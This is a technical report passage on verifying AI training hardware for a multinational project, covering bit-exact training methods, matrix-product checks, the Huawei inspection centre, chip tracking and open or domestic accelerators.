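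The method gave identical weights on three types of accelerator, all from NVIDIA. Both models were small. ResNet-50, an image classifier, has 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model, has 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The log would be a serious problem for a large run. For GPT-2, it took up about 20 megabytes per 512-token step, although the checker needed only about 20 of its entries. If the log grows in proportion to the number of tokens, a step of 4.7 million tokens, as in OPEN-1B, would need about 180 gigabytes even for a model as small as GPT-2. AI accelerators are also much slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at the narrow formats they are built for.

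The log also lets A influence the result somewhat. If A knows which hardware C will use, it can choose which way to round each close case, so $n$ close cases allow up to $2^n$ different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that A could not embed an arbitrary backdoor this way, because all these models still come from the agreed data and settings. They leave open what a determined attacker could achieve.

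### Operations that give identical bits

The members could instead write every operation so that it gives the same bits on any hardware. Arun and colleagues' library, RepOps, does this. When it multiplies matrices, it computes the entries of the result in parallel but adds the terms of each entry in a fixed order. They tested it on four NVIDIA accelerators, using 32-bit numbers and one accelerator at a time. Training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps than with ordinary PyTorch on an A100, and 374% longer on the older T4.

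Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B with a later version of RepOps, which copies the behaviour of the least capable hardware it supports. For example, it makes every chip treat extremely small numbers as zero, as Apple's chips do. The team lists NVIDIA accelerators, ordinary processors and Apple chips as able to replay a step. But training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with ordinary PyTorch. RepOps is also proprietary, so C would need the source code from its maker, Gensyn.

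A fixed order is not enough if the matrix circuits of two vendors round differently. CertiSum, the method that Rhyner and colleagues developed, avoids rounding altogether for most sums. Each number in MXFP4 is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign, and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale that is a power of two. Measured in the smallest unit present, the numbers in a row of one matrix and a row of the other become integers $a_k$ and $b_k$. An accelerator's 32-bit running total can hold any integer up to $2^{24}$ exactly, so nothing is rounded in any order of addition if

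$$\sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$$

If all the blocks in each row have the same scale, the integers are at most 12. A sum of 8,192 products is then at most $8{,}192 \times 144 = 1{,}179{,}648$, which fits easily. When the scales differ, the integers grow and some sums no longer fit. CertiSum uses quick upper bounds to find sums certain to fit, and computes the rest with slower, exact methods. In training on educational web pages, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results needed no more than 24 bits.

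The MI350X and GB200 produced identical losses for all 200 steps, and identical weights and optimizer states at the end. This is the only test among these works that trained a model on accelerators from rival vendors and got the same bits. The test was short and used only 4,096 tokens per step and at most four accelerators from each vendor.

| Method | Hardware tested | Largest model | Time compared with normal | Different vendors? |
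|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | Three NVIDIA accelerators | 117 million weights | 1.2 to 1.4 times; 1.3 to 1.7 for the checker | No |
| RepOps (Arun and colleagues) | Four NVIDIA accelerators | 1 billion trained, 8 billion fine-tuned | 1.7 to 4.7 times for the 1-billion model | No |
| Later RepOps (Donaghy and colleagues) | Trained on NVIDIA's H100 | 1.61 billion | 5.2 to 6.8 times | Listed as supported |
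| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 | 8 billion across vendors, 14 billion on AMD alone | 1.12 to 1.77 times, measured on AMD only | Yes |

CertiSum's overhead depends on the data. Switching from web pages to source code slowed its steps by 16% to 22%, while the ordinary versions barely changed. With large batches it was still as fast as training in bfloat16 or up to 1.24 times faster, so a project that would otherwise use bfloat16 might lose no time. But the project would have to accept a 4-bit format, and Rhyner and colleagues expect the quick method to succeed less often in 8-bit formats.

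Cankaya instead imitates the original hardware in software. His program, which runs on an ordinary processor, reproduced the results of several NVIDIA accelerators bit for bit, including a full pass through a language model with 4 billion weights. The original machine runs at full speed and only has to record details such as library versions and batch sizes. The work covers finished models and not training, where attention kernels often add numbers in an unpredictable order. To copy some of NVIDIA's circuits, the program uses a table of every possible output, recorded from a real chip. If an implant had permanently changed one of those outputs, the table would contain the change, so C should compare the table with correctly computed values.

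### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

C can check a matrix product without repeating it. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published the method in the 1970s. Textbooks write the product as $AB = C$, but the letters $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ avoid confusion with the members here. Suppose that an accelerator returns $Z$ as the product of $X$ and $Y$. C picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether

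$$X(Yr) = Zr$$

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ operations. The test needs only three matrix-vector products, or $6n^2$ operations, which is about $3/n$ as many. For $n = 8{,}192$, that is about 1/2,700.

In exact arithmetic a correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most $1/s$ if C draws each entry of $r$ from $s$ possible values. Let $D = XY - Z$ be the error and suppose that its entry $d_{ij}$ is not zero. Entry $i$ of $Dr$ is then $d_{ij}r_j$ plus terms that don't involve $r_j$, so at most one value of $r_j$ can make it zero. With only two possible values, 20 independent tests reduce the chance of missing the error to less than one in a million.

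Rounding weakens this guarantee, because the two sides no longer match exactly even if nobody has tampered with $Z$. C can do its own part in 64-bit arithmetic, but $Z$ still contains the accelerator's rounding errors. Suppose that each entry has an error of typical size $\sigma$ and that $r$ consists of random $+1$s and $-1$s. Each entry of $Zr$ contains 8,192 of these errors, with a combined size of about $\sqrt{8{,}192}\,\sigma \approx 90\sigma$. An implant could change one entry of $Z$ by somewhat less than $90\sigma$ without being detected, though a full recomputation would easily reveal the change. If the accelerator stores $Z$ in bfloat16, $90\sigma$ is roughly 15% of a typical entry. Repeating the test with new random vectors helps little, because the rounding errors in $Z$ stay the same.

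The guarantee holds again if the numbers are integers. *Slalom* (2019), by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, runs a trained model partly in a protected area of an Intel processor and partly on a faster graphics chip that it does not trust. The graphics chip does the matrix products, and the protected area checks them with Freivalds' test and handles everything else. Slalom converts the weights and inputs to integers so that the test is exact. The protected area can also compute $Yr$ in advance and reuse it, because a finished model's weights never change. This saving is lost in training, where the weights change at every step.

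C could run the test on its own processors, without a second accelerator platform. Moving the matrices to those processors would take longer than multiplying them on the accelerator. Three 8,192-square matrices in bfloat16 come to about 400 megabytes, which would take 6 milliseconds to move over a link that carries 64 gigabytes a second. An accelerator that performs a quadrillion operations a second needs about 1 millisecond to compute the product. C would therefore test a sample of products, or use the method to settle a dispute over a single one. The test would not check whether $X$ and $Y$ were the right inputs.

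### How many steps to recheck

The formula for rechecking kernels applies here too. If an implant alters $k$ steps and C rechecks a fraction $p$, C will repeat at least one altered step with probability $1-(1-p)^k$:

| Fraction rechecked | 1 altered step | 5 altered steps | 30 altered steps | 300 altered steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
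| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that C detects every altered step it repeats. If a loose tolerance makes it miss nine out of ten, the chance that it catches at least one of 300 altered steps when it rechecks 1% of all steps falls from 95% to 26%.

They also assume that C can pick individual steps to repeat. If the cluster saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, C has to repeat whole 100-step stretches, and an attacker can put 300 altered steps into three consecutive stretches. Rechecking 1% of the stretches would then catch the attack only 3% of the time.

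More frequent checkpoints would need a lot of storage. Each checkpoint of a trillion weights and their running averages, at 12 bytes per weight, would be 12 terabytes. But the cluster could hold the starting state of each step in memory until C has received the hash of the result and decided whether to check it. This would take 1.2 gigabytes on each of 10,000 accelerators.

If C chooses the steps to check truly at random and keeps its choices secret until the hashes arrive, an implant designed to act only on unchecked steps can only guess which ones they are. It could more easily tamper with work that the members forgot to include, such as fine-tuning after the main run or the final conversion of the weights to a smaller format, so C should treat these as training steps too.

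### What two platforms may share

Shared software is the main weakness of the comparison. PyTorch runs on both AMD's and NVIDIA's accelerators, so an implant in PyTorch or the data loader could change both runs in the same way, and the results would still match. C should rebuild the shared software from source and write its own code to confirm which examples were in each batch. Even a perfect match doesn't rule out a backdoor in data or source code that all the members accepted.

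Shared factories and memory suppliers are less of a problem for this check. TSMC makes the main chips for both AMD and NVIDIA, and the MI350X and GB200 use the same type of high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies produce. In the running example, B might fabricate both platforms. But an exact comparison would miss B's implants only if they caused identical errors in two unrelated designs that store the weights in different places. If C accepts a tolerance, the errors from each implant only have to stay within it.

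B would find it easier to tamper with the server that compares the results, so C should compare them on a machine from another source. The check covers only results, so a chip that computes correctly while leaking the weights will pass.

### The cost of a second platform

C's engineers would have to port the training program to the rival's accelerators. They could use slow, simple kernels, because they need to repeat only a fraction of the run. If those kernels take three times as much computing as A's, rechecking 1% of the steps adds 3% to the project's total.

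The second platform still has to be fairly large. Just holding the 12 terabytes of state would take 42 MI350X accelerators with 288 gigabytes of memory each. To recheck 1% of a 10,000-accelerator run as it happens, C would need about 100 accelerators of equal speed, or about 300 with the slower kernels.

Exact methods slow the whole run because A's cluster must use them for every step, including those that C never checks. A 40% slowdown would extend a 90-day run to 126 days, whereas a tolerance would add nothing to the run itself. The members would also be limited to number formats that both platforms support. MXFP4 is an open standard that AMD and NVIDIA both build into their chips, but A might have to give up a faster format of its own.

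A project could reduce this overhead by using exact operations only in periods of training that C chose at random. But A's cluster would have to know when to switch, so an implant could be set to tamper only during the ordinary steps. C therefore has to either use exact operations throughout the run or accept a tolerance within which a patient attacker can hide changes.

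## Negotiating inspection between states

Most of C's checks depend on what A and B agree to hand over, including source code, layouts, spare chips and hashes from the run. The closest precedent is Britain's inspection of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. That inspection gave a customer state access to a foreign supplier's source code for more than a decade.

### Britain's Huawei centre

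Huawei set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under a 2010 agreement with the British government, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *HCSEC Report*. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed its work. Its staff of about 40 needed the same clearance as British intelligence officers. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. If they disagreed, GCHQ decided. When the centre moved in 2018, British government security teams judged the new building secure enough, and teams from Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all the company's source code.

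Reading the source code was useful only if the executables in British networks had been built from it. The centre first tried to show this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. Huawei promised the rest in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017.

Even so, the board's three reports before 2018 all concluded that any risks to national security "had been mitigated", according to The Independent's *Huawei poses security risk to UK telecoms network, British spies warn*. The later entries in the table come from the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* and the 2019, 2020 and 2021 editions, each covering the previous year's technical work.

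| Report | Executables matched to source | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | One product, not yet in use | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | Still one, in a version no operator could deploy | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2020 | Eight product builds | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2021 | Eight product builds, as planned | Progress on known faults, no overall improvement in quality |

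Most of the delay came from Huawei's build process. The centre found build machines full of leftovers from earlier builds, tools that gave different output from the same input, and components with the same version number but different contents. It had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings.

The centre also accepted executables that didn't match the originals bit for bit, as long as they were equivalent and Huawei could easily explain the differences. That was a sensible compromise given how messy the build process was, but an implant could hide in a difference that inspectors wrongly accept as harmless. In 2020 the board still considered this matching work a special project for Britain that Huawei might not sustain.

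A match is also no evidence that the code is good, as the board pointed out. The centre reported several hundred flaws and other issues to British operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state was responsible. This is reassuring about the reported flaws, but a deliberate flaw would be hard to recognise among hundreds of accidental ones.

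The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found no major concerns. Its inspections still had practical limits. In 2019 four operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to examine each version. In 2020 six of nine hardware deliveries arrived late, though the board found that this did no harm. More seriously, a contractual matter restricted which products the NCSC could choose to inspect.

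American sanctions did more to end the arrangement than anything the inspectors found. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and because the centre was part of Huawei, it had trouble buying some testing tools. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020 to get around this. Huawei also began replacing American components, so inspectors had to examine unfamiliar hardware. The UK government's *Legal notices issued to 35 UK operators* (2022) ordered the removal of Huawei equipment from public 5G networks by the end of 2027, on the grounds that the sanctions had made the equipment's security unmanageable.

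The public could also see less of the centre's work. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had released no board report since 2021, although the centre was still operating. The government later closed the board, citing "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

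The NCSC reasonably saw the discovery of so many problems as a sign that inspection was working, since Britain learned what it could not rely on. But inspection did not give Britain the power to make Huawei fix its build process. C should insist on reproducible builds before it accepts any equipment, because Britain took about nine years to get from its first attempt to eight matching builds.

### The H20 dispute

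On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown (TRT World, 2025). It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents, but its statement described no test of an H20.

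Nvidia replied within a week: "There are no back doors in NVIDIA chips. No kill switches. No spyware." Jiahui Huang reports in *Nvidia Reiterates Its Chips Don't Have Back Doors* that the company argued any secret backdoor is a vulnerability hackers could exploit. This is a good reason not to build one, but it doesn't show that its chips have none. To show that, Nvidia would have had to open its firmware and circuits to the kind of inspection Huawei accepted in Banbury.

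The two sides may also have been arguing about different things. Thubron's *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips* reports that, according to some experts, much of the tracking technology is already in the chips. A chip could therefore help reveal its location without containing a backdoor.

The dispute was never publicly resolved, and neither Nvidia's documents nor any technical finding by the regulator appears to have been published. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* reports that American officials have since approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers. That approval does not address China's security concerns.

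### Tracking chips abroad

Tracking became a requirement for some customers in late 2026. Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, is software that customers install to monitor their accelerators. It can estimate a chip's location from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip answers a message after $t$ milliseconds, its distance $d$ from the sender in kilometres is at most

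$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t$$

A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres. Congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the owner can make a distant chip seem close only by having a nearby computer answer in its place. That computer would need the chip's signing key, so the check is only as reliable as the chip's attestation.

In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the tool if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November it announced a broader rule requiring some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool to confirm their chips' identity and location in US Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the rule covers more than 100,000 accelerators.

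Smuggling is the reason given for the rule. American prosecutors have charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, and a tracking tool could show that chips have left an approved building. Nvidia will also visit customers to check. But tracking can't show who is using a chip over the internet, so Hardwareluxx's *KI-Chip-Exporte* also covers an American rule on remote access, which has been in force since 19 November.

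Customers have reasons to object. A list of a country's accelerator locations is valuable to an enemy, and a supplier that requires one monitoring program today could demand a more intrusive one later. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedures. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, so the tool is less intrusive than critics might fear.

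For C, the main problem is that the tool lets the supplier and its government check the customer but gives the customer no way to check the chips. In a joint project, inspectors could count the accelerators in the building and check them against the identity certificates they recorded at acceptance. If A insisted on tracking as well, the members could run the software on a server they all control and let A see only whether any chip had moved.

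### Equipment that both sides can trust

Nuclear arms control has a version of this problem in which the inspection equipment is suspect. Inspectors could confirm that an object is a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that hides the measurement and shows only a pass or a fail. The inspectors worry that a device from the host would pass a fake warhead, while the host worries that a device from the inspectors would record its secrets.

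One answer is to agree on a design, build several identical units and choose at random how each is used. Suppose the host supplies $n$ units, and the inspectors pick one at random to measure the warhead and take the others apart. If the host has altered one unit, it escapes detection only if the inspectors pick it for the measurement, which has a probability of $1/n$, or 10% with ten units. If the host has altered two or more, at least one will be among those taken apart. The host can keep the unit that measured the warhead, in case it has stored anything secret. The method assumes that the inspectors can recognise an altered unit.

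That assumption is easier to satisfy with simple hardware. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. The chip is simple enough to examine in full, and its designers could hardly have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. Old compilers have the same advantage in diverse double-compiling.

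Neither idea works directly for accelerators. C needs thousands of working accelerators, so it can't destroy nine out of every ten, and nobody could train a large model on a 6502. But the members could use both ideas for the few machines that support the inspection. A very simple computer could draw the random numbers that decide which steps C rechecks, or compare two short hashes. It could not hash a large checkpoint, because at an assumed 1,000 bytes a second, 12 terabytes would take about 380 years. For that job, the members could buy ten ordinary servers, use one and take the rest apart.

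### Proposals for AI agreements

Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements are mostly meant to detect whether a state is using its chips for forbidden training. They face the same difficulty, because a state could tamper with the equipment meant to monitor it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them.

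*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses tamper-proof hardware that would block prohibited uses of a chip, and so enforce an agreement as well as verify it. This would be convenient, but it would require even more trust in the chip's maker. If A designs the hardware, A could leave itself a way to bypass the block, so C would again have to inspect A's circuits.

Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), reasonable assurance would likely take some combination of tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and on-site inspectors. If the treaty's technical body decides that these are not enough, the owner must turn the hardware off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that it stays off. The draft compares this to American slaughterhouses, which can't operate unless government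 inspectors are present.

Turning the machines off is a good fallback because inspectors can confirm it with simple equipment, such as a power meter. It suits a ban better than a joint project, whose members want the machines to run. Those members could instead adopt a milder rule that pauses the run at a checkpoint whenever C can't complete an agreed check.

### What C would need, and what it would cost the others

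C's technical checks and Britain's experience suggest five rights:

| Right for C | What A or B would give up | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Full source code and build tools | Trade secrets, and knowledge of flaws in A's products | A reading room that both sides approve |
| Chip layouts | A's designs, and circuitry that A licenses from others | A file with only the type and position of each cell |
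| Random chips to destroy | The chips, and clues to B's manufacturing methods | A joint laboratory that keeps the images |
| A veto over updates | Quick security fixes and some control of the schedule | A time limit, with an exception for emergencies |
| A free choice of what to inspect, with delivery deadlines | The ability to keep sensitive products out of view | A fixed number of inspections a year |

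The chips are the cheapest of these. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, destroying 300 accelerators would cost $12 million, or 0.3% of the price of a 100,000-chip delivery. Reviewers are also affordable. HCSEC completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 with 38 staff, so a team of that size could probably examine each of the 23 firmware items in NVIDIA's GB300 list at least once a year, though keeping up with every update would be harder.

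Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. C could pass A's designs to its own chip companies, and a reviewer can remember a good idea even if no file leaves the room. A's own companies and government probably also use the same accelerators, so anyone who finds a flaw in the firmware learns how to attack them too. Britain had this advantage over Huawei. The centre normally reported flaws to Huawei and the British authorities at the same time, but it could delay giving Huawei the full details if a flaw was of national significance, and it did so in 2019. A would want a firm deadline for C to report every flaw it finds, and C would want one for A to fix it.

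The veto is the hardest right to grant, because C could use it to delay the project for unrelated reasons. A could reasonably ask C to name a specific technical objection and let a third member decide whether it is valid. Without such a rule, A might leave known flaws unpatched rather than negotiate over each fix.

C should settle all of this before it pays for the equipment or commits its own data and electricity. Britain already had Huawei equipment throughout its networks when the inspectors found the worst problems, and replacing it took years. A third country's sanctions later changed the equipment and hampered the inspectors. The contract should therefore require A and B to store enough approved spare parts, tools and source code for C to finish inspecting the run even if an outside government cuts off supplies.

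## Replacing untrusted parts with open or domestic hardware

C could replace some of A's and B's products instead of inspecting them. People often confuse the two usual suggestions, open hardware and domestic hardware. Open hardware lets outsiders read the design, whoever makes the chip. Domestic hardware puts the design or the factory under the control of a member's own state, but the design may stay secret. OpenTitan, for example, is an open security chip made by a Taiwanese company. Huawei's Ascend accelerators are domestic chips for China, but Huawei doesn't publish their circuits.

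### What is open in each project

A chip project can publish its circuit description, layout, firmware and process data (the design rules and cell libraries that a factory gives its customers), but few projects publish all four.

| Project | Circuit description | Layout | Process data | Firmware | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | Open | Closed | Closed | Open | In Chromebook laptops |
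| Caliptra | Open | Depends on the chip around it | Closed | Open | Version 2.1 available, 2.2 in development |
| OpenBMC | n/a, runs on closed chips | n/a | n/a | Open | In use on many servers |
| RISC-V accelerators | Usually closed | Closed | Closed | Varies | On sale |
| Open process kits | n/a | Designers may publish it | Open | n/a | Mostly for 130 and 180 nm |

OpenTitan is a root of trust, a chip that checks firmware at startup. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that Nuvoton was making the chip and that Google expected to use it in its data centres later in the year. More than 40,000 tests run on the design every night. C could read what the chip should do, but the layout stays closed because it contains the factory's own cells, so C would need Nuvoton's help to compare a delivered chip with its layout.

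Caliptra matters more to a training cluster because it is a block that designers build into larger chips, including accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022. Caliptra measures firmware and signs attestation reports, so it could replace the closed measuring code that C would otherwise have to trust. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that hosts the project, version 2.1 also supports ownership transfer, which lets a machine's owner endorse the code that may run. If the members held the owner's key jointly, an accelerator could reject an update that only A had signed. The H100 can't do this. C would still need evidence that A included the block unchanged and that the closed circuits around it don't bypass it.

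C can read and rebuild OpenBMC, but OpenBMC is only firmware. It runs on closed chips from companies such as ASPEED, and server makers often add their own code. A BMC's maker normally signs all its firmware as one image, so attestation covers only the image as a whole. A talk listed in the programme that CHIPS Alliance (2026) published in August proposes measuring each software package separately and listing it in a public append-only log. C could then see which packages an update changed and review only those.

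RISC-V is an open instruction set, the list of instructions that a processor accepts. Anyone may build a RISC-V processor without paying for a licence, but they may keep its circuits secret. Tenstorrent, a North American company, sells accelerators with RISC-V cores and publishes most of their software. Nobody appears to have published a complete design for an accelerator comparable to current training hardware.

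Open process kits take this approach furthest. SkyWater and GlobalFoundries in the United States and IHP in Germany publish the data needed to design chips for some of their older processes. C could combine these kits with open design tools to regenerate the layout from the circuit description, which would make the layout something like a reproducible build. The drawback is that older processes fit far fewer transistors into the same area. TSMC's N3P process fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. A 130 nm process fits roughly a million, which is enough for a root of trust but far too few for a competitive accelerator.

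### From an open design to the delivered chip

C can't tell from an open design what B's factory made. OpenTitan's processor core is Ibex, and Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex that swaps two or three cells for look-alikes. C could read every line of Ibex's circuit description and find nothing wrong, because the change would be only in the chip. An open design even helps a dishonest factory employee, who doesn't have to work out what each wire does.

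It helps C more, though, because C gets a reference that the designer of a closed chip can withhold. Many reviewers can also search the design for implants in it that chip imaging would miss.

In the project *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, Fraunhofer AISEC is working with Google and OpenTitan's steward, lowRISC, to find weaknesses in the manufactured chip. The tests should show how well the chip resists attack, but a chip that resists outsiders well could still differ from its published design.

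Large cloud companies have a similar problem with the hardware they buy. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), presented at a January 2026 NIST session, argues that they must verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do so alone. Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a non-destructive method that uses data from the production line. In the running example, B would supply that data, so the method would help C against someone who swapped chips after they left the factory, but much less against B.

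Designers can also make a chip easier to inspect. They can leave out look-alike cells, as Dorschel and colleagues recommend, and replace the empty filler with cells that take part in a self-test, so that an attacker can't use the space unnoticed. They can choose a package that leaves the back of the chip visible to an infrared camera.

Andrew Huang, who proposed that kind of infrared inspection, took a different approach with Precursor, a handheld device whose processor is a circuit that the owner loads onto a programmable chip. The factory can't know where the owner will put each part of the circuit, so an implant aimed at one wire would probably miss. C could use a different arrangement on every device. However, programmable chips are slow, and C would have to trust the software that arranges the circuits.

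### National chip programmes

A domestic programme gives a state legal power over the chip's designers or makers and some protection if another government cuts off supplies, but it doesn't guarantee that everything in the chip is domestic. In the table, the Huawei figures come from Epoch AI and Cambricon's target comes from Tom's Hardware. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates Cambricon's 2025 shipments. The other rows describe designs as their developers announced them.

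| Programme | Performance on paper | Volume | Fabrication | Main foreign dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Huawei Ascend 950 | About half an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic | 1.5 million Ascends of all types in 2026 (estimate) | SMIC | Chipmaking machines, some memory |
| China: Cambricon | Below NVIDIA's current chips | 142,000 in 2025 (estimate); target of 500,000 in 2026 | SMIC | Chipmaking machines, memory |
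| Europe: SiPearl Rhea1 | 80-core host processor, not an accelerator | Small | TSMC | Arm cores, Korean memory, US design tools |
| Japan: Preferred Networks MN-Core 2 | About 40% of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic | Small | TSMC | Fabrication, US design tools |
| South Korea: Rebellions Rebel-Quad | About equal to an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic | Small | Samsung | US design tools, Dutch lithography machines |
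| India: C-DAC AUM | 96-core host processor, not an accelerator | None announced | TSMC (planned) | Arm cores, fabrication, memory, US design tools |

China's programme is by far the largest of these, but its chips have had many foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company, in breach of American export controls. Epoch also estimates that in 2026 only about 240,000 Ascends will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, while another 750,000 will use a slower type that could come from Chinese suppliers. According to TrendForce, Huawei has given the Ascend 950's memory its own brand names but has not disclosed who makes it. A foreign member would need to know the manufacturer to inspect an Ascend.

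South Korea has the most complete domestic chip supply, since Samsung can make both logic and memory. Japan is trying to catch up in fabrication through Rapidus, a new company that plans to mass-produce 2 nm chips in 2027 with technology from IBM. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that every advanced factory needs, but European chip designers still have their most advanced designs made in Taiwan. India's first large commercial chip factory, which Tata is building with Taiwan's Powerchip, is for 28 nm and older processes.

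Nearly all advanced chip designs pass through software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. Relying on it is a supply risk, since the United States suspended sales of this software to China for several weeks in 2025. It is also a security risk, because if the software added a trojan to a design, a domestic factory would build it into the chip.

### What switching would cost

The best public data on how much performance a state gives up by switching to domestic chips comes from Huawei's Ascend line. NVIDIA's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, while the Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion. Training widens the gap because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a GB300 has eight to ten times the training performance of a 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory.

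Replacing 10,000 GB300 accelerators would therefore take 80,000 to 100,000 950DTs. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT. At those prices, the 950DTs would cost $1.6 billion to $2 billion, compared with $400 million for the accelerators they replace. The order would also use a quarter to a third of the 950DTs that Epoch estimates will be produced in 2026. C would have many more servers to inspect, each with its own BMC.

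Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, which is the strongest evidence that large models don't require NVIDIA's chips. TechInsights' *Google Cloud Next ’26* (2026) describes a new TPU that Google built for training. But TPUs are designed in the United States and made in Taiwan, so for most states they are as foreign as NVIDIA's accelerators.

The largest claim for Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a delivery company. Its model card for *LongCat-2.0* describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, about 48 billion of which are active for each token, trained on more than 35 trillion tokens without having to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight and token, so the run needed about

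$$6 \times (4.8\times10^{10}) \times (3.5\times10^{13}) \approx 10^{25}$$

operations. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find this feasible in about 33 days on the 50,000 domestic accelerators that Meituan reported. They infer from the chips' small memory that these were probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar. Meituan has not published the run's duration or failure rate, and outsiders can't verify its account. The finished model performs below the leading ones.

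Other runs are smaller or cover only part of the process. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with more than a trillion weights on 8,192 Ascend chips. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) used 12,288 Intel GPU tiles at about 90% scaling efficiency, but trained their largest model on only 100 billion tokens. The two models they trained in full each took about a four-hundredth of LongCat's computation.

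Attempts to train DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips have had mixed results. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for R2 on Ascend, even with Huawei engineers on site to help, and went back to NVIDIA. A team that included Huawei later did further training on the finished V4-Pro using at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This doesn't show that anyone trained V4 from scratch on Ascend, and the traces in V4-Flash's starting weights match NVIDIA's Blackwell.

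Moving a training program to new chips can also introduce faults. Before one large run, Liu and colleagues found that the training loss differed between two hardware platforms. When they loaded the same weights and data on both, the first predictions matched but the corrections to the weights did not. The cause was an inconsistency in weight decay, a rule that slightly shrinks the weights at each step. To find such faults, they start with a tiny model on one chip and enlarge it until the difference appears. C's engineers would need to do the same before they could tell a porting mistake from an implant.

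Huawei's software is less mature than NVIDIA's but may be more open. NVIDIA keeps its main kernel libraries closed, whereas Huawei (2026) announced that it had fully open-sourced CANN, its equivalent of NVIDIA's CUDA. Epoch AI, however, describes only "many" of the components as open. C should test Huawei's claim by rebuilding the libraries and comparing them with the executables that Huawei ships. If they match, C could check more of the software on Huawei's slower chip than on NVIDIA's faster one.

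### One member's domestic chip is another's foreign chip

In a joint project, a domestic chip solves the problem only for the member that controls it. If A's rival joined and the project switched to the rival's accelerators, A would be in C's position. The same problem arises in ordinary trade. Huawei promotes Ascend in China as a replacement for NVIDIA, and it is also looking for customers in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei would be another foreign supplier to those buyers.

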